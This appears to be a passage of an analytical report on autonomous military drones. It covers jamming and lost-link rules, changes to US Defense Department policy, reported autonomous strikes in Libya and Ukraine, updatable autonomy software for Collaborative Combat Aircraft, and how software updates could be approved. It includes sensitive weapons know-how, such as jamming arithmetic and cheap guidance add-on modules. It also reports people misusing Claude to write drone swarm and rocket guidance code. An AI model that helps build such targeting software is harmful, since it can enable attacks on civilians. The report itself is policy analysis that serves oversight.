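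People are hard to identify for similar reasons. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically but do not fire by themselves. A company representative told the BBC that the software might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may wear the same uniform (BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). The warning carries some weight because the company could profit from saying the opposite.

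### Ways to keep a person connected

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre that carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jamming has no effect on it, that it gives off no radio signal to detect, and that it can fly along trenches or inside buildings without losing the picture. The pilot can watch the target until impact and can still turn the drone away. The Russian versions reach 10 to 25 km, and some reports give the latest ones a range of 50 or even 65 km. However, fibre-optic drones are heavier, slower and harder to fly, and the cable can snag. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* reports that they make up 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones.

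A relay, usually another drone flying higher up, can pass signals over a hill. It also reduces the jammer's advantage. If the relay is 2 km from the attacking drone and the jammer is 0.5 km away, the jamming is 16 times stronger than the control signal, instead of 256 times stronger without the relay. But Kostiuk and colleagues note that the enemy can easily detect relay drones. Satellite links work beyond the horizon, though ground robots lose the connection under trees.

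Better radios also help. If a radio hops unpredictably among 100 channels, a jammer that can't follow it must spread its power over all of them, leaving 1% for each. In the example of the 8.5 km flight, the distance at which jamming equals the control signal would shrink from 4.25 km to about 0.8 km. The American company Skydio designed its X10D drone to resist jamming after its earlier X2, which used fixed frequencies, struggled against Russian jammers in Ukraine. Russian jamming did not neutralise every drone without military-grade communications, although The Economist's *How Ukraine is winning the drone-jamming war* (2025) reports that many analysts had expected it to.

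The same contest between jamming and countermeasures has taken place over satellite navigation. Russian jamming cut the accuracy of American Excalibur artillery shells from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. In 2026, Russia's own guided bombs, which fly to coordinates and don't need to recognise anything, became significantly more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers attribute the improvement to modernised satellite navigation (Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026)).

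### Does jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

Jamming does make some onboard control close to indispensable for radio-controlled drones. Whether it forces an army to let the weapon choose its target depends on the mission:

| Mission | Least autonomy that could work | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target at known coordinates | Navigation without satellites, or a better receiver | People, before launch |
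| Vehicle 8 km away with a jammer on it | None with a fibre-optic cable; otherwise terminal guidance | The pilot |
| Position behind a hill | None, with a cable or a relay | The pilot |
| Moving truck 100 km away, with a relay or satellite link until lock-on | Terminal guidance | The pilot |
| Moving truck 100 km away, with no link after launch | Onboard search and selection | The weapon |

Only the last mission requires the weapon to select its own target. ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also the setting where autonomy is most dangerous, because nobody can step in when the model is wrong. Even without communications, a commander has other choices, such as waiting for the truck to come within reach of a link or not attacking it.

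Practice in Ukraine mostly fits this pattern. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots still flew drones to the target by hand, while neural networks handled recognition and the last stretch of the flight. The Norwegian article added that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media.

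Russia has gone further. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version of the Molniya strike drone with no antenna and no operator, which Ukrainian forces had to shoot down because there was no signal to jam. Such a drone also doesn't reveal its crew's location. An army less worried about hitting the wrong vehicle has less reason to accept the weight of a cable or the cost of a relay to keep an operator connected.

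Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason to put AI on board. A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming but still ties up a pilot from launch to impact. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central technological aim was to take people out of direct combat. The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the BBC in late 2025 that thousands of systems able to find and attack targets by themselves could be in place by the end of 2026, and stressed that the soldier launching one would need no piloting skills. That forecast comes from someone who sells the technology, but his emphasis on piloting skills suggests that needing fewer trained pilots is part of the appeal. Even if no one could jam the link, armies would have a strong reason to let drones pick their own targets, because each drone would otherwise still need a pilot.

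## What weapons do after losing contact with their operators

A weapon whose software can act without a pilot needs a lost-link rule, which sets what it will do if it loses contact with its operators. People have to choose the rule in advance, sometimes years in advance, because nobody can send the weapon instructions once the link fails. Developers decide which responses the software offers, and policy may rule some of them out. A commander or crew then picks one of the remaining responses for the mission. If nobody picks one, the developers' default applies.

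A Modern War Institute article describes proposals to give machines fixed conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting, engaging or aborting when communications or navigation get worse. The main options are listed below, from least to most delegation.

| What the weapon does without a link | Who chose the target | Can anyone still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns or disables itself | Nobody, since it doesn't attack | There is no attack to stop |
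| Waits for the link to return | The operator | Yes, because it attacks only after contact resumes |
| Continues to a chosen fixed point | People, before the link failed | No |
| Continues against a chosen moving target | The operator, before the link failed | No |
| Searches for a target of an approved type | The weapon, within a type and area that people chose | No |
| Attacks anything it recognises | The weapon, from whatever its developers trained it to recognise | No |

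"No" here means that nobody can intervene. The weapon may still break off on conditions that somebody set beforehand.

Even the cautious options carry risks. A drone that flies home may lead the enemy to its crew, and one that disables itself comes down with its explosive still on board. Waiting only postpones the decision, because the drone needs another rule for what to do when its battery is about to run out.

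A drone that loses contact while heading towards a chosen bunker or truck cannot be recalled, but a person has still chosen what it will hit, unless its tracker switches to another truck on the way. If the drone starts searching for a target instead, nobody has chosen the particular target it attacks.

Letting a drone attack anything it recognises gives developers an unusual amount of influence, because they choose which objects the model is trained to recognise. The Ukrainian company ZIR's model, for example, recognises civilian cars as well as tanks, so a drone using it could attack cars unless a commander had approved only tanks.

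Somebody must also decide how long a link has to be down before it counts as lost. Links near a jammer tend to drop and return, so a rule that takes effect after two seconds may make a drone abort many attacks needlessly. But if the rule takes effect after ten seconds, a drone flying at 90 km/h covers 250 metres out of contact before any safeguard applies, compared with 50 metres under the two-second rule.

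The Modern War Institute article is mostly about what should happen when conditions improve again. It argues that a weapon's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Suppose a drone has permission to attack a truck, then loses both its link to the pilot and its view of the truck behind some trees. If the signal returns for half a second, the drone shouldn't regain permission to attack, because the pilot has had no time to check that the truck now in view is the same one.

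### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's original directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones, to be designed for lost communications. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon could not select and engage any target or specific target group that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone could still return, wait or continue attacking a target the operator had already selected.

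In January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the 2012 directive and dropped that clause. A copy of the old text is still on an official website and is easy to mistake for current policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and criticised the removal of several references to "control", but did not mention that the clause had been deleted.

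The deletion may have changed less than it seems to, because the definitions still lead to much the same restrictions. If a drone's makers intend it to choose targets when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode and is no longer just semi-autonomous. The 2023 text generally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not modify a weapon to work this way without that approval. The main exceptions are for defensive weapons that an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

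The 2012 directive also had a senior review, so the change mainly made the rule less clear. An engineer could read the old clause as a design requirement, but now has to work out from the definitions that a drone's lost-link rule can make the drone an autonomous weapon.

The 2023 directive does keep its more general rule that a weapon must stop or get input from an operator if it can't finish within its commander's limits. Without a link, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must stop. But losing the link does not trigger this requirement by itself. If a commander sends a munition to search a stretch of sea for six hours without contact, the munition is still within the commander's intentions when it loses its radio link.

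The 2023 text was the latest version when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in March 2026. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did so. The law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but this notification does not make the change public.

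### Does a rule to abort hand victory to the jammer?

If every drone aborts its mission when it loses its link, a defender can stop them all with just a jammer. War on the Rocks argues more broadly that autonomous weapons are becoming critical as American forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It also argues that people exercise their judgement when they authorise force before deployment, so a weapon that continues without a link can still be carrying out a human decision.

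How far this argument applies depends on when the link fails. In two hypothetical raids of 100 drones each, 10 drones per raid keep their link throughout. In the short-range raid, 80 drones lose contact after their pilots have chosen a target and 10 lose it before. In the long-range raid, 10 lose contact after their pilots have chosen a target and 80 lose it before.

| Lost-link rule | Drones that can still attack, short-range raid | Drones that can still attack, long-range raid |
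|---|---|---|
| Abort | 10 | 10 |
| Continue only against a chosen target | 90 | 20 |
| Search if no target has been chosen | 100 | 100 |

At short range, a rule to abort would be ruinous, but letting drones continue against chosen targets recovers nearly all of the loss. Searching adds only 10 drones. At long range, searching adds 80, and this is where the argument for it is strongest. Even there, relays, satellite links and fixed targets can reduce the need for it. (The table counts only drones able to attack. Some of those that search will attack the wrong thing.)

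The opposing argument is that human judgement is needed most when contact fails. ARI's reason was that nobody can step in if the model is wrong. Another reason is that the limits meant to replace an operator can fail at the same time as the link. If jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, a drone may drift out of its permitted area while its software still places it inside. If it then searches for trucks, it may search a road that its commander deliberately excluded.

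If a drone starts searching for its own targets whenever its link fails, anyone with a jammer can trigger the search, including a friendly unit, and so can a hill that blocks the signal. The drone gains freedom to choose targets just when its operators can no longer see what it is doing, whereas the Modern War Institute article advises that its permissions should contract.

The 2012 clause therefore seems right in principle. A weapon that loses contact may keep the permissions it already had, or lose some, but it should not gain any. Under this rule, a drone could finish an attack on a truck that its pilot had chosen. A commander could still launch a weapon to search for targets without contact, but would have to approve that use from the start, with limits on area, time and type of target. If the weapon can no longer establish that it is within those limits, it should abort, even though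 this means jamming will sometimes succeed.

American policy accepts some risk in letting weapons continue after they lose contact. The 2023 directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but says that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

### Libya and the V2U

Weapons may already have killed people while out of contact with their operators, though the evidence is much better for some cases than for others. The oldest well-known case is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters and supply convoys with armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator.

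If that is right, the force delegated the search to the weapon, and people at the tactical level presumably chose only where and when to launch. But the panel did not establish which weapon attacked which convoy, or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating autonomously. It also described the attacks as remote, which fits a piloted drone at least as well. The manufacturer maintains that an operator has to approve the attack. Outsiders would need the munitions' internal records or the launching unit's orders to settle the question, and neither is public.

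The evidence on Russia's V2U comes from captured hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the munition carries a camera and a small Nvidia computer, and that it can search for and select targets by itself. Planners would set the area and the types of target, leaving the munition to select the specific object. Ukraine is a party to the war, but others can inspect the hardware. The hardware shows that a V2U could select its own target, though any particular one may have been flying to a fixed point. Until the summer of 2026, nobody had reported deaths from Russia's tests of drones that select their own targets, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

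### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier. The drones were set to find and attack targets by themselves, with no connection to an operator, and they sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). After piloted drones flew over the area, reviewers concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

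By this account, delegation was nearly total. People chose the area and time, and the software chose everything it attacked there. The software had no link to an operator, so the lost-link rule applied throughout the mission. Nobody has said publicly who authorised the test, or at what level of command.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies the story with "if true", which seems right. The account comes from one manufacturer, who wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to show that the technology works, though admitting to the test also invited criticism. The later flight could reveal bodies and a damaged truck, but not what killed the soldiers, because many other weapons were in use on the front line. The reported result also doesn't explain what most of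 the ten drones did, since two soldiers and a truck are at most three separate targets.

One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That is possible, but the ban could also explain why the test was not repeated.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

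The evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives their reasons for thinking the drone had no pilot. It was one of a group of about six Molniya drones, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside. At least one was unencrypted, so they could read the stored images of terrain and the code listing the types of object the drone would recognise and attack.

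The investigators believe that operators sent the drone to a specific filling station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the final target. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank.

Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) called the drone fully autonomous, but this is less clear under the American definitions. The tanks at one chosen filling station could count as a "specific target group", in which case the operators had selected the group and the drone was only choosing within it. If the drone would have flown on to look for propane tanks elsewhere, it was autonomous. The classification depends on what its software would have done if it had found no tanks at the station, which nobody has reported.

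The operators left the choice of tank and the final approach to the drone but kept the choice of place. The drone had no antenna, so they could not call it off after launch. It is not publicly known whether a headquarters or the launching unit chose the place, but sending explosives to a filling station in a city put civilians in danger however well the software worked. The reported cause of the deaths was a flying error, with no sign that the software mistook a person for a target. A piloted drone can also hit a building, though a pilot might have seen the people nearby and turned away.

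Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, each with an Nvidia module, and Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. That drone flew in the same group, so it is reasonable to conclude that it worked in the same way, but this is still an inference.

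### How anyone could know afterwards

The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, argues that when drones fly jammed missions without a pilot, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. Zaporizhzhia suggests that this is a little too strong, because investigators learned a good deal from the computers. But each clue leaves other explanations open:

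- **No antenna and no radio signal:** this rules out a pilot using radio. A fibre-optic drone doesn't need radio either, though it would leave a cable and spool behind, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot.
- **A camera and a computer:** the drone may have used them only to navigate.
- **Code that lists types of target:** this shows what the software could recognise. It doesn't show what it matched in the last seconds of the flight.

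Together, these clues make a fairly strong case that the Zaporizhzhia drones could select targets without a pilot. Showing that one did so would require a record from the flight, such as saved images with the software's labels and scores.

Records of what an attack drone did after losing contact rarely survive, because the drone destroys its own computer when it detonates. In Zaporizhzhia, some drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. As these weapons become more reliable, investigators will probably have fewer duds to examine.

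Armed forces could keep better evidence themselves. Before each flight, the launching unit could save a copy of everything it loads onto the weapon, including the software version, permitted area, target types and lost-link rule. That copy would survive the explosion and show what people had allowed the weapon to do, though not what its camera saw. The American directive calls for weapons whose technology and data sources "relevant personnel" can audit, but that doesn't give outsiders access, and the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

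## Combat autonomy as updatable software

Armed forces increasingly treat autonomy software, the programs and trained models that let a vehicle navigate, recognise targets and act, as a product separate from the vehicle. They can replace the software while the vehicle stays in service, so a unit will soon have loaded many different versions onto its drones. Each replacement may change what the weapon can attack.

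The main American example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. General Atomics builds the FQ-42 and Anduril builds the FQ-44 (tested as the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production and bought the autonomy software under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately". The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run.

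### Flight control at the bottom, mission autonomy above

The aircraft's software has a lower layer, flight autonomy, that keeps the aircraft stable and safe, and an upper layer, mission autonomy, that works out how to carry out a task. An Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

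Suppose a fighter pilot tells a drone to intercept an aircraft to the north. Mission autonomy picks a route, speed and angle of approach, and sends a request, such as a new heading and altitude, to the lower layer, flight autonomy. Flight autonomy then moves the control surfaces and throttle, and limits any turn that would overstress the wings.

A standard interface, which the U.S. Air Force calls the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, connects the layers. The government owns it, and every software supplier must comply with it. The Air Force says this lets it put the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whichever company wrote them, and avoid depending on one supplier.

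The separation also lets engineers update the mission software often without risking the aircraft's basic airworthiness. But it divides the software by its effect on flight safety, so a new version of the upper layer can change what the aircraft attacks without making it less safe to fly.

### One aircraft with several programs, one program on several aircraft

On 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's mission autonomy program, Hivemind, took over and ran a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's program, Lattice, repeated the tests and landed. Earlier that month, a third program, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours on commands from a ground operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

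Later tests came closer to combat. A YFQ-44A has fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, according to a July Air Force photo caption in *Test phase* (Healy, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level directives in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation and through beyond-visual-range combat tactics, both for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the aircraft are now in their largest evaluations to date.

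The Air Force describes these aircraft as semi-autonomous, which under the Pentagon's directive would mean that people select their targets. Shield AI (2026) goes further, claiming that Hivemind "understands commander intent". The flights show that the software can follow orders and fly tactics, but they don't show that it would detect when an order no longer served its purpose.

Six companies may now sell mission autonomy for the aircraft. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can still license software from any of the six during the six-year contract. The choice can change quickly, since in February the Air Force was not considering Anduril's Lattice for this first batch of aircraft.

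The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback and by performance in combat. This gives companies a reason to fix faults quickly, but it could also reward software that attacks too readily. Operators soon notice when software misses an enemy aircraft, but they may never learn that it hit the wrong vehicle, so the Air Force would have to measure such mistakes separately.

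The same program can also run on very different vehicles. Besides the YFQ-44A, Hivemind has flown a modified fighter, a Lakota helicopter and the Navy's BQM-177 target drone, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Moving it to a new vehicle can be slow. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, reports that its team took 16 months to get the target drone flying a mission autonomously beyond its remote operator's visual range. The mid-flight switch on the YFQ-44A was quick partly because the aircraft already carried both programs.

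### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test AI pilots. From December 2022 to September 2023 it made 21 test flights for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 4,800 per flight. This shows how much code engineers can rewrite between flights, but it is a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because a single line that lowers a recognition threshold can affect behaviour more than thousands that tidy up the code.

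The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers switched algorithms in minutes during the X-62A aircraft's first AI flights. One team could also update its AI with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. The team could work this fast because the aircraft has a safety system that can cut off the AI, and pilots on board who can also switch it off. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots never had to do so during dogfights against a crewed F-16. Nobody can switch off the AI on an attack drone that has lost its link, so the X-62A's pace is a poor guide to how fast an army could safely update such a drone.

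More recently, the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts of another aircraft over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. At the same time, engineers added an outside company's AI and tested constraints meant to keep any AI within limits that operators set. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the work took about three months.

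### Adding autonomy to a weapon already in service

Ukrainian drone makers use a cheaper version of the same layered design. The drone's ordinary flight electronics are the lower layer, and an add-on guidance module, such as The Fourth Law's, is the upper layer. A drone already in service can therefore gain terminal guidance without changes to its motors, frame or warhead.

The next step may need only a software update. A module with enough computing power to recognise and follow a truck might also be able to search for trucks. At $50 to $100 a module, fitting 10,000 drones would cost $500,000 to $1 million, but copying new software onto installed modules costs very little. An army could therefore buy semi-autonomous drones and later turn them into autonomous weapons without any visible change.

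Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and lacks the common interface that makes it easy for the U.S. Air Force to use the same autonomy software on different aircraft. Each new combination of autonomy module and drone takes engineering work, which slows updates but also keeps a faulty update from spreading to every type at once.

### The update loop

Software on a weapon goes out of date because the enemy and the surroundings change. Suppose an army's drones start diving at a new kind of inflatable rocket launcher. Correcting the mistake takes seven steps:

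1. **Footage:** crews save video of the decoys and send it to the developers.
2. **Labelling:** people mark each object in the images, such as "decoy", "launcher" or "farm truck".
3. **Retraining:** a computer adjusts the recognition model until its answers fit the new labels better.
4. **Checks:** engineers convert the model to run on the drone's small chip and compare it with the old version, on images that neither has trained on.
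5. **Distribution:** the developers send the approved version to the units.
6. **Installation:** crews load it onto their drones.
7. **New footage:** the next flights show whether the correction worked and what the enemy has changed since.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, lists much the same steps for the U.S. military in *Arize Ai*. They include monitoring models after fielding, getting data off the vehicle, and compiling each model for its particular hardware.

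The first two steps can bias the later ones. A radio-controlled drone returns video only while its link works, and the ten quadcopters reportedly tested near Bakhmut sent none. Training footage will therefore tend to come more often from flights a pilot was watching than from flights where the software had to act alone. Labels also pass human mistakes on to the model. If a crew reports hitting an ammunition truck when it hit a baker's van, and an analyst labels the image accordingly, retraining will make the model more likely to attack similar vans.

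### How long an update takes

The U.S. Navy has published figures for one such loop, in underwater drones that look for mines. The drones' recognition models need frequent retraining, partly because seabeds differ. Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, quotes the Defense Innovation Unit's Navy lead as saying that the floor of the Red Sea doesn't look like the floor off Hawaii. An update used to take up to six months.

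In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit cut the time needed to retrain target-recognition models for unmanned underwater vehicles by 97%, to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. A 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days. A Navy officer quoted by ExecutiveBiz said the exercise covered every step from gathering sensor data to returning updated models to operators.

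| Who gives the figure | What they timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and Defense Innovation Unit | Updating a mine-hunting model | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, a supplier | Retraining the model | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Deploying it to underwater drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Striveworks, another company, in Seapower | Retraining and delivering models at sea | Not given | Hours |

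Only the first row comes from the government, and it describes an exercise. The Navy was convinced enough to expand Domino's contract to as much as $99.7 million in April 2026, while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, Stone (2026) quotes a Domino executive as saying that drones trained on Russian mines could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year.

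Update speed matters because each update stays current only until the enemy adapts. If an enemy changes its decoys every 30 days and an update takes 6 days, the drones have a current model for 24 of every 30 days. If an update takes six months, their model is always out of date.

Faster computers have a limited effect on how quickly an army can update its weapons' software, because retraining is only one step. Suppose it takes 4 days to collect the footage, 10 to label it, 1 to retrain, 10 to check the result, and 5 to distribute and install the update. Doubling the computing power shortens this 30-day process by half a day, while halving the time for either labelling or checks saves 5 days. An army in a hurry will therefore be tempted to cut the checks, which are its main chance to catch a dangerous update.

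A six-day cycle for mine-hunting doesn't show that six days is enough for an attack drone. A false alarm about a mine mostly wastes time, though a missed mine is far worse. But a drone that selects its own targets can kill someone on a false match before anyone has seen the error.

### AI that writes combat software

AI can also shorten the loop by writing the code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who began using the company's model Claude in mid-May 2026 to write and test software for a swarm of explosive first-person-view drones. The software covered coordination between the drones, steering onto a target and the command to detonate. A small language model on board was meant to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base.

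The developers designed the drones to select targets and detonate without human approval, and "person" was one of the target types. They trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage taken from the internet and put Russian equipment on a do-not-attack list. They sorted the model's targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and if those were the only labels, the software had no category for civilians.

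Anthropic reports that the group tested its work in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but does not report any use in combat. The company judged that the group was not a Russian state body, could not verify the developers' claims of state funding, and banned the accounts. Because Anthropic could see the developers' sessions directly, its account is better evidence than most reports about weapons software, though outsiders can't check it.

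A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket. When a test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why. The case does not show that AI lets beginners build such weapons. Anthropic says the weapon developers it caught already had expertise and access to hardware, so Claude mainly saved them labour.

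Stealing software is another shortcut. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that took a complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the product. An army that knows how its enemy's recognition software works can copy it or design camouflage to defeat it.

American developers openly use AI to develop military software. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 encourages this but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and projects must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. One reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours to cover as many changed lines as the X-62A team produced. If AI multiplies the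 amount of code, the Pentagon will need more reviewers, or the reviews will become shallower.

The instruction holds developers fully accountable for the code they produce with AI. A developer can reasonably answer for whether the code works as specified, but a commander would normally decide whether a drone should attack a new type of vehicle.

### An update as an order

Suppose an army has 5,000 drones that search for their own targets, and each drone examines one civilian vehicle on its next mission. Under the stricter of the two hypothetical recognition settings from the earlier supply-road example, the drones wrongly accept 0.5% of civilian vehicles as targets and attack about 25 of them. Under the looser setting, they accept 2% and attack about 100. An engineer who switches the drones from the stricter setting to the looser one in an update adds about 75 wrong attacks but doesn't choose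 the individual targets.

A NATO commander who wants to bomb one compound needs intelligence checks, legal advice and an estimate of civilian harm. A change to an autonomous weapon's software settings could affect far more people and still look like routine maintenance. Whoever approves the change is exercising a kind of command, and should have at least the authority needed to order the same thing directly.

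| Change in the update | Effect on targets | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Better navigation | None intended | The engineers responsible for the software |
| Retrained model with the same target types | Different objects may match | The headquarters responsible for the weapon, after comparing both versions |
| New target type | The weapon may attack a new class of object | The level of command that may approve that class of target |
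| Lower recognition threshold | More attacks, including wrong ones | The level that sets the permitted civilian harm |
| Lost-link rule changed from "abort" to "search" | The weapon selects its own targets | The senior officials who approve autonomous weapons, then a commander for each mission |

Under this scheme, commanders at the operational level or above control the most consequential updates. The obvious objection is delay, since a brigade at the front may see a new decoy weeks before a distant headquarters agrees to respond.

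Armies already have a partial answer in their rules of engagement, which lower commanders may tighten but not loosen. A brigade that sees its drones diving at ambulances should be able to raise the threshold for attacking or remove a target type the same day, but not add one. Tightening can also be dangerous, because more selective interceptor drones may let more incoming drones through to the people they are protecting.

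The rule also works better for settings than for trained models. Anyone can see that lowering a threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 makes a weapon readier to attack. A retrained model is a long list of numbers, and the new version may be better at rejecting tractors but worse at rejecting buses. No commander could tell this by looking at it. The approving officer therefore needs a short account of what the weapon will now attack that it previously ignored, how often it makes each kind of mistake, and where engineers tested it. (How much testing and legal review each change needs is a separate problem.)

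Another way to limit what an update can change is to keep some constraints outside the updated software. The X-62A's constraints, for example, are meant to hold whichever AI is flying. A separate program on an attack drone could likewise block any attack outside the permitted area or hours, and a new version of the mission software could not override it. The separate program couldn't enforce a limit on target type in the same way, because it would need its own means of recognising the target.

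According to CSIS, the White House memorandum that ordered the revision of the Pentagon's directive places accountability at every level of command and requires "controllability", meaning that people can monitor an AI system's results and correct it. For software updates, this would mean that a named officer approves each change and can withdraw it.

### When units run different versions

Withdrawing a version is harder than approving it, because an update doesn't reach every weapon at once. Some drones are in crates, some are with units that have poor connections, and some are already in the air. If 80% of the 5,000 drones receive an update in the first week, 1,000 will still be running the old version.

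Suppose an ally donates armoured vehicles of a type that the enemy also uses, and the update enables drones to recognise the ally's markings. The 1,000 drones without the update may attack friendly troops. If a headquarters orders every unit to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley, it has in effect given two different orders, depending on whether a unit's drones have the update.

Versions can also conflict within a single attack. If one drone labels a vehicle "launcher" and passes the label to a second drone, the second may attack something its own model would have rejected. Collaborative Combat Aircraft could have a related problem if the Air Force licenses software from several companies. The shared interface lets each program fly the aircraft, but two programs may respond differently to the same instruction from a fighter pilot.

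Commanders can reduce the risk by naming the required software version in the mission order and grounding drones with older versions. Software could also carry an expiry date, after which a drone could not select targets until its crew updated it. This would leave some units short of weapons when they most need them, so a commander would need authority to grant exceptions.

If every weapon runs the same version, they also share its errors. If the model mistakes one make of farm truck for a rocket launcher, every drone will make that mistake on the same day. Software companies often send an update to a small share of users first and watch for problems. An army could do the same with a few closely watched drones whose pilots still approve each target, and update the rest only after people have reviewed the targets the software proposed.

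## Testing and approving weapons whose software changes

Armed forces designed their approval procedures for weapons that stayed the same after testing. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a blog post by barristers at Pump Court Chambers, says of such weapons that "the thing you reviewed was the thing that went to war". If a drone gets a new recognition model every week, test results for one version may not hold for the next.

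### The ordinary route to approval

Verification checks that the weapon meets its specification, for example that a drone breaks off within one second of leaving its permitted area. Validation checks that the specification itself is right, since one second may be too long if a hospital is next to the area. Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change the design. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in realistic conditions, ideally against people who are trying to fool it.

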